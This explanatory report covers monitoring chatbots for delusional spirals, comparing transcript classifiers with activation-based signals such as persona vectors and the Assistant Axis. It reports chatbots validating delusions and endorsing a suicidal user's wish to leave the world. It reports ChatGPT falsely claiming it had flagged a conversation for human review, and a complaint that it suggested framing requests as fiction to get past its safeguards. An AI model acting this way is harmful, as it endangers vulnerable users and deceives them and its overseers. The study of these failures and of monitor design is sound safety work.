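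GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour per turn through the API as on the website. The website version also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5, by contrast, was slightly worse on the website. No simple correction would therefore turn an API score into a score for the website.

GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5 on the website, and the gap was wider through the API. Human graders agreed only moderately on individual turns, but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

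GPT-4o scored better in the replay of real logs than in the logs themselves, even though the replay used an API, where Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4o to be worse than on the website. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4o, but if the same held for the version in the replay, switching to the API should have made its scores worse. That makes the choice of especially harmful windows a more likely explanation for the improvement.

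Companies can change a model without changing its name. When Kirgis and colleagues retested the same API model two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. A score is therefore reliable only for the date of the test.

Even the website tests left out ChatGPT's memory of the user, which is part of ordinary use, because the assistants used temporary chats to stop one conversation from affecting the next.

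The averages also don't show when a model offers help. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside support about equally often over a whole conversation, but GPT-4o made referrals often from the start and most often at the fourth turn. In a spiral that lasts for weeks, a user may have forgotten a referral from the first evening by the time they need it.

### How much of the drift needs a person?

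Language models wrote both sides of the conversations in two of these studies, so a chatbot can produce the harmful text of a spiral without a human taking part. But people wrote the instructions: Aquilina and colleagues told the simulated user what to believe and when to become more distressed, and Kirgis and colleagues gave Kimi K2 the personality of a "seeker". These experiments show that a chatbot will follow a partner who keeps pushing, but they can't show how it would behave without that pressure.

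The simulated user followed a fixed script and never reacted to anything the models wrote. Over the 30 days, the four models that never recognised an illness still shifted from factual explanations towards psychological interpretation, so the change did not depend on feedback from the user. However, his messages became more disturbed every day, and the models may only have been responding to that.

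The flywheel effect that Mehta and colleagues estimated from real logs is a reason to suspect that some drift comes from the model itself.

A more direct test would be to have two copies of one model talk to each other, with no assigned characters, starting from many unrelated subjects. If the conversations kept settling on the same themes, such as awakening or cosmic unity, those themes would be an attractor state, a condition that a system tends to reach from many different starting points. The drift would then come from the model, and a user would only have to keep the conversation going. If the conversations stayed near their opening subjects, the user's messages would explain more of where a spiral ends up.

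## How transcript classifiers flag a conversation

A transcript classifier scores the words of both the user and the model, so it can flag a spiral without determining which of them is driving it. Anyone with a saved chat log can run one, because it doesn't need the model's activations. An internal signal is worth the extra trouble only if it outperforms a well-configured transcript classifier.

### From text to flag

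An engineer first chooses the text window, which is how much of the conversation the classifier reads at once. A single message is quick to read but often means little without the ones before it. Moore and colleagues gave their annotator each message and the three before it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a language model read whole conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude.

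The classifier then scores the window for a defined behaviour, which may be the user's, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, or the chatbot's, such as endorsing a delusion. A small model trained on labelled examples can score messages with little computing power. A large language model following written instructions needs more, but it can apply a subtler definition, and an engineer can change the definition by rewriting the instructions.

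A threshold turns each score into a yes or no. The engineer also needs a rule for combining scores over time, such as taking the highest score in the conversation, averaging recent scores, or counting the flagged messages from one account in a week. Only a rule that covers the whole account can connect separate chats. Many of the chats in Moore and colleagues' logs were short, so a monitor that started afresh with each one would often have had little text to assess.

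A flag has an effect only if the company connects it to an action, such as changing the chatbot's next reply, showing the user a crisis line, or sending the conversation to a human reviewer.

### Two rules on one conversation

Suppose a classifier scores each reply to the surveyor from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorses a delusion. One rule flags any reply that scores 8 or more. Another flags the conversation when the average score of the last four replies reaches 5.

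| Turn | What the chatbot's reply does | Score | Average of last four | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers a question about pi and rivers | 0 | 0.0 | |
| 2 | Calls his four maps a remarkable find | 3 | 1.5 | |
| 3 | Compares him to famous amateurs | 4 | 2.3 | |
| 4 | Agrees that the bends follow a hidden rule | 5 | 3.0 | |
| 5 | Agrees that the rule could be a script | 5 | 4.25 | |
| 6 | Proposes an alphabet | 6 | 5.0 | Average rule |
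| 7 | Offers a first translation | 6 | 5.5 | |
| 8 | Dismisses his friend's objection | 7 | 6.0 | |
| 9 | Tells him the message is meant for him | 9 | 7.0 | Single-reply rule |
| 10 | Drafts his letter to the geological survey | 3 | 6.25 | |

The average rule flags the conversation at turn 6, where (4 + 5 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 5, because several moderately worrying replies are enough to trigger it. The single-reply rule doesn't flag it until turn 9.

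Averaging scores across messages can miss sudden danger. If one message scores 9 and those around it score 1, a four-message average never rises above (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 3. An unexpected statement of suicidal intent could produce this pattern on a self-harm scale. To catch both sudden and sustained danger, a monitor needs to check individual scores as well as the average.

The two rules may not raise false alarms equally often, so the three-turn gap doesn't prove that averaging is better. But the choice of rule could determine whether an internal signal appears to flag the conversation earlier than the classifier. Both rules use the same scores, yet a probe that flagged this conversation at turn 7 would be two turns ahead of the single-reply rule and one turn behind the average rule.

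### Adler's test on the Brooks transcript

OpenAI developed text classifiers in 2025 research with MIT and released them publicly. Steven Adler ran some of them on a sample of 200 messages from Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, Futurism reported.

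These rates are good evidence that existing tools could detect the behaviour in a real spiral, but much weaker evidence that they could tell a spiral from ordinary chats. Like Moore and colleagues' study, Adler's test included no harmless conversations, so it can't give a false-alarm rate.

The percentages also don't show when a monitor would have raised a flag. If ChatGPT was already this agreeable on the first day, a rule based on agreement could have flagged Brooks before he had any false belief, but it would probably flag many contented users too. If the rate rose as his theory grew, the increase might be a better warning. Plotting the scores in order over the full transcript could show which happened.

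### The moderation flags in the Raine lawsuit

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, sued OpenAI. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's moderation system analysed every message and image in his conversations from September 2024 onwards and gave each a probability of containing self-harm or other harmful content.

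They allege that the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

If the figures are right, the number of flags depended heavily on the threshold. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, and a 90% threshold would have left only 23 flags over the whole period.

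Whether a rule used a count or an average would also have mattered. The lawyers allege that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If each "chat" is one message, and December was similar to January, then about 1% of messages were flagged in both periods. At 36 messages a day, for example, 2.5 flags a week would be 1.0% of 252 messages. By April, 20 flags a week would be 1.0% of 2,100 messages. The average score might therefore have barely changed, while the account's weekly count of flags would have risen about eightfold.

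Counting words is less informative. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did. That total can't show how many replies were harmful, because a reply may mention suicide either to encourage it or to urge someone to call a crisis line.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing on 25 November 2025, it called the death "a tragedy" and argued that his full chat history supported a different account, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. OpenAI's lawyers said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. They also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, including to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", according to Insurance Journal (2025). These arguments concern the cause of his death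 and what ChatGPT told him. The moderation system could still have flagged his messages, so the arguments don't settle whether the alleged flags are accurate or what OpenAI should have done about them.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about its monitoring

OpenAI's public statements from 2025 partly describe its own detection. That October, it estimated that about 0.07% of people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Santa Clara University reports that the corresponding share of messages was 0.01%. OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week.

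OpenAI must have classified conversations somehow to produce these estimates. But it could have done so afterward, using a sample, so the figures don't show that a live monitor checked every conversation or that any of those people received help.

In Nolan (2025), *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, an OpenAI spokesperson described safeguards for people in distress, such as referrals to professional help and prompts to take breaks in long sessions. OpenAI had already announced changes to help ChatGPT "better detect signs of mental or emotional distress". OpenAI has had a year to change its systems since then, so these statements are a poor guide to what ChatGPT runs in October 2026.

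### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied text classification to a far larger set of ordinary conversations, 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They measured how often a chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. They call these risks forms of "disempowerment potential". The first, which they call "reality distortion", is the closest to a delusional spiral.

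The analysis had four stages:

1. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, along with those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each risk. It also rated four conditions that might make harm likelier, such as the user's vulnerability or attachment to the chatbot.
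3. Opus wrote structured summaries of the behaviour it had found.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group without quoting users verbatim, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

Flattery or failing to correct a small factual error counted as mild reality distortion. Validating a questionable belief counted as moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information counted as severe.

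Opus rated reality distortion as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and vulnerability as severe in about one in 300. In 0.048% of conversations, it found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. The researchers think this is probably a lower bound, because people may act after the chat ends or never mention what they did.

The 0.076% figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but neither can be used to confirm the other. OpenAI estimated the share of users who showed signs of an emergency, while Sharma and colleagues measured the share of conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs. Their severe category also includes fabricated facts unrelated to delusion, and a spiral spread over many chats might never reach "severe" in any one of them.

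The groups of conversations rated severe contain behaviour also seen in the documented cases. In one group, Claude used phrases such as "SMOKING GUN" and treated technical glitches and social media activity as proof of organised persecution, over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. In most groups with moderate or severe reality distortion, the problem worsened over the conversation, so a rule that tracks scores over time might flag such conversations before the worst reply. The estimate of how common this was is rough, because a language model made it from descriptions of groups and not from individual conversations.

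Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's severity ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level. This is a generous measure on a four-level scale, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The result shows that Opus rarely made large errors, but an engineer who wanted to flag severe conversations would also need to know how often Opus confused "severe" with "moderate".

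Among conversations with user feedback, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to interactions that Opus rated as moderate or severe. A company can't rely on bad ratings to find these conversations, because users may like the replies that put them at risk.

This study was retrospective, so it shows what Anthropic's models can find in finished conversations. It can't show how soon they would flag one in progress, or which monitors Anthropic runs on live chats.

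### What text-based monitoring misses

People in distress often write indirectly. Someone who writes that they are "ready to go home" may be leaving a party or thinking about death, and a classifier can't distinguish the two from that message alone. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards had failed in cases where "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Indirect language is one plausible cause. Including earlier messages helps only if the user was more explicit in them.

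Role-play and fiction can lead a classifier to flag harmless conversations or miss a real crisis. Sharma and colleagues' classifier was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also flagged people who had told Claude to call *them* "Master", and many coding conversations that contained comments like "Problem solved, my master". A complaint against OpenAI alleges that a user got past ChatGPT's safeguards by presenting requests as part of a story, and that the chatbot had suggested doing so. A rule that exempts all fiction would miss such a case, but without any exemption the classifier would flag many people who are only writing novels.

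Some harmful patterns consist entirely of replies that look harmless one at a time. The surveyor's letter scores only 3 at turn 10, because drafting a letter is an ordinary request. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest 50 to 100 times or more and usually sent its words unchanged. Because each draft is ordinary help and the pattern was more often steady than escalating, an average of single-message scores would stay low throughout. The classifier would have to read enough of the conversation to detect the repetition.

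Even a classifier that reads more of each chat can miss a delusion that develops across several chats. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't follow a belief from one chat to the next. Chatbots that remember past conversations make this problem worse because a user can open a new chat and continue an old delusion. A monitor that tracked each account could connect the chats, but the company would have to keep an ongoing record of its users' mental states.

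Reading everything is also expensive. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 messages of 100 words each. Reading each message once comes to 100,000 words, and reading each one with the three before it comes to about 400,000. Rereading the whole conversation after every message would come to

100 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 100 × 500,500 ≈ 50 million words,

or about 500 times as much as reading it once. Engineers can avoid much of this by saving the classifier's earlier computations or by keeping a running summary. But a summary might omit the remark that later turns out to matter.

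Screening with a cheap model first also saves money, but it lowers recall. Sharma and colleagues' screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe problem, so it discarded about one in ten before the better model could read them. If the better model then caught 80% of the problem conversations that passed the screen (a made-up figure), the whole system would catch 0.9 × 0.8, or about 72%, of all problem conversations.

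A correct flag may be of little use if it comes late. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, reportedly came to believe that he had contacted a conscious entity inside OpenAI's software and that the company had killed it. On 25 April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he intended violence. Nolan writes that ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage his anger, before its safety filters activated and it urged him to seek help. Police shot and killed him the same day. It isn't clear from the account what triggered the filters, but an explicit threat comes much later than the belief behind it.

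### Missed conversations and unused flags

A better detector, whether it uses text or activations, can help only if the existing one missed the problem. If the existing detector flagged the conversation and nobody acted on the flag, the company's response was at fault.

The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems failed both to detect an emergency and to act on earlier warnings. A photograph that Raine sent on the day he died allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though his earlier messages had produced hundreds of flags. If so, the moderation system missed an obvious emergency, perhaps because it scored the image without the earlier text. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of his conversations, despite flagging 377 messages. It says OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations for signs of crisis, but it describes only what that analysis "would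 have revealed" and doesn't claim that it produced a flag.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. This may explain why the company did not act. A moderation system could still have scored Raine's messages automatically with nobody assigned to look at the results, but the court has yet to establish whether it did.

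In Brooks's case, Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting ChatGPT's excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Adler's own test supports the claim that these tools could have detected it in Brooks's chat, but doesn't show that OpenAI was running them on the chat at the time. Futurism noted that the company had not said it was using them at all. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI ignored a flag or there never was one.

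When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, it told him that it had sent "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". None of this was true, but even Adler, who knew OpenAI's systems from working there, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to flag conversations for review. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

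Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the harm to him and quoting the conversation. According to Adler, they sent mostly generic or misdirected replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and didn't pass his case to the team responsible for user safety.

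## Persona directions and drift away from the assistant character

A company that runs its own model can score the model's activations as well as the transcript. It can score them along a persona vector, which is the direction for a single character trait, or along the Assistant Axis, which measures how close the model is to its default assistant character, regardless of which role might replace it.

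### How a persona vector is made

Suppose an engineer wants a vector for impoliteness. She needs replies from one model that differ in politeness and in as little else as possible. *Persona Matters* (2026), which uses such vectors to study how models write and mark short answers, describes a typical procedure:

1. Write five instructions that encourage the trait ("be harsh") and five that encourage its opposite ("stay respectful").
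2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have another language model score the replies from 0 to 100, and keep only those that score at least 50 for coherence and for showing the intended trait.
4. Record the model's activations at every layer for the replies that remain.

The vector is the average activation with the trait minus the average without it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models on 53 traits, defines the terms of the formula:

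v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) over replies x in D⁺ − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x) over replies x in D⁻

Here D⁺ is the set of replies that show the trait, D⁻ is the set of replies that don't, and |D⁺| and |D⁻| are the numbers of replies in each. h(x) is one layer's average activation over the tokens in reply x.

The subtraction works because both sets answer the same questions. What the model computes about a question's subject appears in both averages and largely cancels out. Any other consistent difference between the sets stays in the vector. For example, if the harsh replies are also shorter, the "impoliteness" vector will partly measure brevity. Filtering can cause a similar problem if it removes the replies to some questions from one set but not the other.

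Models acquire these directions early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed several traits, including sycophancy, through the training of newer open models. In one of them, Apertus, the vectors for different traits were distinct after 1.4% of the training text but kept changing before they settled. That is a reason to extract the vectors again for each new model.

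### What a reading before the reply can predict

An engineer can take a reading at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, or average it over the whole reply. Only the earlier reading could let the engineer stop a harmful reply before the user sees it.

Anthropic found that the earlier reading predicts the reply, but the test was fairly easy because the prompts contained instructions about the trait and the vectors had been built from similar instructions. Suppose prompts that ask for flattery project to about 6 and prompts that ask for frankness project to about 1. The projection would predict flattery very well over all the replies. Yet among the prompts that ask for frankness, one that projects to 1.2 might lead to no more flattery than one that projects to 0.8. A monitor for delusional spirals has to detect these smaller differences, because the user rarely instructs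 the model to flatter and the pressure builds gradually.

Persona vectors can also activate on text that looks harmless. Anthropic applied them to a large set of real chats that developers might use as training data, and found some problem examples that a language model had missed when reading the text. For instance, some requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector. Training a model on the chats with the highest sycophancy readings made it more sycophantic, so the readings helped predict the effect of training. In a live monitor, however, the same sensitivity could cause false alarms about people who know they are role-playing.

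### How the Assistant Axis is made

A persona vector is useful only if the engineer knows which trait to look for. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for a more general direction in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 replies. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, which a jester and an editor might answer differently. A second language model judged how fully each reply adopted the role, and the researchers averaged the first model's activations over suitable replies to get a vector for the role. They also collected 1,200 replies to the same questions from the model answering as itself.

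The axis is again a difference between averages:

a = m − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n) / n

where m is the average activation for the default assistant and r₁ to r_n are the vectors for the roles that the model played fully. A high projection onto the axis means that the model is close to its assistant character, and a low one means that it is closer to the average role.

Any two averages have a difference, so Lu and colleagues checked whether this one mattered to the model. They calculated the direction along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models it ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default assistant sat almost at the consultants' end. The cosine similarity between this direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

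The researchers also added the axis to the models' activations, or subtracted it, while the models were writing. Subtracting it made the models more likely to adopt a role completely. When Gemma was playing a judge and the researchers asked who it was, it normally called itself "Judge LawBot" and explained that it was an AI. With the axis subtracted, it replied, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Subtracting more of the axis often produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role.

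This style resembles the talk of awakening and souls in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, so the axis is a plausible signal for at least some spirals. But a similar style doesn't prove a similar internal state, and outside researchers can't read GPT-4o's activations to check.

Part of the axis seems to come from ordinary human roles that the model learned about before it was trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues added the axis to versions of Gemma and Llama that had not been trained as assistants and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Adding the axis made the models describe supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious or spiritual purpose less often.

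### Which conversations cause drift

Persona drift is movement away from the default assistant character during a conversation. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had the three models talk with simulated users about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. They wrote five user characters for each subject, including a graduate student who turns to a chatbot late at night when her therapist isn't available. Each character had 20 topics, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns per subject. They used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 to simulate the users, and gave the tested models no role to play.

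During coding, the average projection stayed in the assistant's usual range. It was mostly steady during writing too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. In therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI, all three models moved towards the role-playing end, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most when the subject was AI.

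Four kinds of user message tended to come before replies far from the assistant end:

- pressing the model to reflect on itself, as in "You're still hedging";
- demanding to know what its experience is like;
- asking for writing in a specific voice;
- disclosing something painful, such as hands shaking too badly to make a pot in a pottery class.

Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the models close to the assistant end.

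Lu and colleagues also tested how well the user's latest message predicts the next reply's position on the axis. For each model, they converted 15,000 messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and fitted a regression. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the replies' positions, but only 10% of the variation in how far each reply had moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

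The regression is weaker support for that conclusion than it appears, because the subject of a conversation could account for much of the result. Suppose replies about coding sit at about 20 along the persona direction and replies about AI consciousness at about 5. The subject alone would then predict a reply's position quite well, but not whether the latest reply had moved from 5.2 to 4.9 or from 4.9 to 5.2. The regression also left out the previous reply's position, so it can't measure how much that position matters.

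Another example gives more direct evidence that drift can reverse. A user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and Qwen's projection started far from the assistant end. As the user turned to ordinary how-to questions, the projection returned to the assistant range. Qwen had been answering every unethical request, but after the how-to questions it refused the next one in half of the reruns.

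Mehta and colleagues, by contrast, estimated from real logs that a chatbot's own earlier endorsements of a delusion had the largest average influence on whether it endorsed one again. Both findings could be true, since a model might return to its assistant character for a question about spreadsheets and endorse the delusion again as soon as the user brings it up. A monitor should therefore not treat a return to normal readings as proof that the danger has passed, especially since the user may still believe what the model told him an hour earlier.

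### How closely drift is linked to harm

Lu and colleagues tested whether a low projection predicts harmful replies. They combined the 275 role instructions with ten unrelated questions to make 2,750 opening turns for Qwen and the other models. They then continued each opening separately with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack.

The projection in the opening turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful replies in the next turn (r between 0.39 and 0.52), so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. Farther away, the rate of harmful replies depended on the role the model played. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave many more harmful replies as a demon.

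In this experiment, the reading came a full turn before the harm, so a monitor could have used it as a warning. However, the researchers assigned the roles openly and measured help with wrongdoing. They didn't measure how often a model that had drifted on its own would confirm a delusion.

### Two simulated spirals

Lu and colleagues looked at that kind of harm in a few conversations with simulated users. In one, the user talked to Qwen about AI consciousness. Qwen first wrote that it was not aware in the way a person is, but was also "not just pattern matching". The user rejected this caution and insisted that they could feel something else happening. As the user kept pushing, Qwen's projection fell.

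The user then mentioned that family members were worried about them. Qwen's projection was already far from the assistant end, and it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". When the user brought up the family's concern again, Qwen said that a relative "can't see what you see" and called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. The projection stayed low for the rest of the conversation.

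These replies closely resemble GPT-4o's reassurances to Ms. A, the real patient who believed she could communicate with her dead brother. A small open model can evidently produce the same kind of reassurance, although a simulated user can't show how it would affect a person.

In the other conversation, the simulated user became increasingly attached to Llama. Llama first answered that its main purpose was to provide assistance, but later told the user that it had never interacted with anyone like them, and it gradually took on the role of a romantic companion. Llama's projection declined slowly over the same turns. The user said they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, and finally that they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama did not treat this as an emergency and endorsed the idea.

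In both conversations the projection was already falling before the worst reply, which suggests that a monitor could have flagged the problem in time. But a transcript classifier might have flagged it just as early, because the Qwen user's claim to feel another presence and Llama's claim to a special relationship were both visible warning signs. The two conversations were also selected to illustrate drift, so they can't show how often a similar decline leads to no harm.

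### Activation capping

Engineers can also use the axis to change the model's replies. Anthropic had found that steering against a persona vector while a model writes can suppress a bad trait but makes the model less capable. Lu and colleagues tried a more limited intervention, activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection falls below a set value:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

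Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ (tau) is the lowest projection allowed. The "cap" is therefore a lower limit on how much the model resembles the assistant. If h · v is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ.

For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and τ be 4. An activation of (2, 1) has a projection of 2, which is 2 below τ. The formula adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (3.2, 2.6), whose projection is 1.92 + 2.08 = 4. An activation of (3, 4) has a projection of 5, which is already above τ, so the formula leaves it unchanged. The formula never changes the part of an activation at right angles to v, so the model can keep most of what it has computed about the subject of the conversation.

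Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of projections over a large collection of role-played and default replies. They applied the cap at eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. They report that this percentile is close to the average for ordinary assistant replies, so the cap may also slightly change many of them.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without intervention, 65.3% to 88.5% of them succeeded, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, although Anthropic's summary of the research gives roughly 50%. Even a 60% reduction would still let about 26% to 35% of the prompts succeed.

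The researchers found no overall drop in performance on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some scores rose slightly. But they had tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the best trade-off, so the same setting might do a little worse on new tests. The four tests also didn't cover fiction and role-play, where a cap that holds the model close to its assistant character seems most likely to do damage. It could, for example, make a novelist's villain less convincing.

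Lu and colleagues then replayed the simulated spirals with capping on and the user's messages unchanged. Qwen's replies discussed AI consciousness in a more measured way and no longer reinforced the delusion. Llama's replies still offered support, but they suggested contact with other people and identified the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues don't claim that these replies were the best possible. Only the models' activations were changed, so the axis has some causal influence on such replies. The replays can't show whether a real user would have accepted the more cautious answers or left for another chatbot.

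### Other models, languages and longer sessions

The three models Lu and colleagues studied are much smaller than leading commercial ones, and none reasoned before replying. Later research tests some of these findings elsewhere.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied two even smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas or styles. Some features distinguished the detached assistant from a model immersed in a role or story. A user's strong emotions sometimes activated this immersive state even when nobody had asked for role-play, and the replies became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma entered the state immediately, while Llama drifted into it over several turns. Danilov and colleagues consider this shift a feature-level counterpart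 to drift along the Assistant Axis.

If some other models behave like Gemma, a monitor that looks for a gradual decline could miss their drift. The study also found that assigned roles kept many of the features associated with the assistant, while characters in stories did not. A single line from "assistant" to "role" may therefore oversimplify what changes inside the model.

*ContextEcho* (2026) challenges the finding that coding keeps models from drifting. In long sessions with 23 leading models from ten organisations working as coding agents, it found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in how they identified themselves and in their tone. Condensing the session history into a summary did not reliably remove the drift, but a single reminder of the assistant's role largely restored the usual tone. The study measured drift through the models' behaviour, so it can't confirm that their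 activations moved along the axis. Session length may explain the conflict, since Lu and colleagues' coding conversations lasted at most 15 turns.

Language creates another problem for a monitor. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Their English version, built from only 30 roles and 50 questions, had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, which is good evidence that the extraction is reproducible. The English axis's similarity to those in other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

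The thresholds transferred even less well. In all 30 other languages, the model's average default state fell below the threshold set for English, and the gap was largest for languages with little text on the web. A cap with English settings would therefore alter ordinary assistant replies in all 30 languages, and an alarm with the same threshold would probably flag many harmless conversations. Any company that used the axis worldwide would need to calibrate it separately for each language.

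### Drift without delusion, and delusion without drift

A low projection doesn't by itself mean anything is wrong. A user who asks for a ghost story wants the model to leave its assistant character, and someone discussing a painful experience may get a kind and sensible reply from a model that has drifted a little. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen promised a withdrawn user that it would be with them forever and never encouraged them to see other people. The harm came from the promise, and a warmer tone alone would not have justified a flag.

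The projection could also miss a spiral, which may be the more serious error. A model can flatter a user without leaving its assistant character. Lu and colleagues found that the traits closest to Llama's default assistant included "supportive", "generous" and "diplomatic", which are good qualities in an assistant but could easily accompany too much agreement. They also found that practical requests kept models near the assistant end, so the projection can stay high when the surveyor asks the chatbot to check his measurements or edit his letter to the geological survey.

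The axis may therefore detect some spirals much better than others. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that romance and talk of sentience would tend to lower the model's projection onto the axis. A million words of technical discussion about a false mathematical theory, as in Allan Brooks's case, might barely change the projection. Testing that on Brooks's original model would require OpenAI's cooperation, but an engineer could replay his transcript through an open model and measure the projection at each turn.

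Such a replay would also rely less on simulated users, who Lu and colleagues acknowledge may not behave like real ones. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) used real transcripts in a related way. It had models state their assumptions about the conversation at successive points in eight transcripts, each more than 500 turns long, from six people harmed in delusional spirals. Assumptions that the researchers expected to encourage sycophancy increased over time for GPT-4o and Gemini but decreased for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, possibly because it handled long conversations badly. Although these are stated assumptions and not projections, the Llama result suggests that a trend found in 15 simulated turns may not continue through 500 real ones.

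## Sycophancy directions and how well they transfer

The Assistant Axis could miss a spiral in which the chatbot remains a polite, helpful assistant but agrees too much. A sycophancy direction seems better suited to that case. But a direction measures whatever separated the two sets of replies used to build it. A sycophantic model may back down on a fact, flatter the user, soothe their feelings or adopt their view of the world, and a direction built for one of these behaviours may not detect the others.

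People who read chatbot replies also perceive more than one kind of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed a questionnaire for rating chatbots and found three dimensions: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Obsequiousness was associated with negative views of the chatbot and excitement with positive ones, so user complaints are unlikely to reveal every kind.

### False agreement and praise

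In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise share a direction. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and kept only questions the model answered correctly when the user didn't suggest an answer. In one example, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. Accepting this is sycophantic agreement, while accepting a correct claim is genuine agreement. To create examples of sycophantic praise, they added compliments to the user, such as "That was such an insightful question".

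They then calculated a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour. In the early layers of their main model, Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Between layers 20 and 30, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction was nearly at right angles to both throughout the model. The choice of layer matters because a monitor that read an early layer could mistake genuine agreement, such as agreeing that 18 − 12 is 6, for sycophancy.

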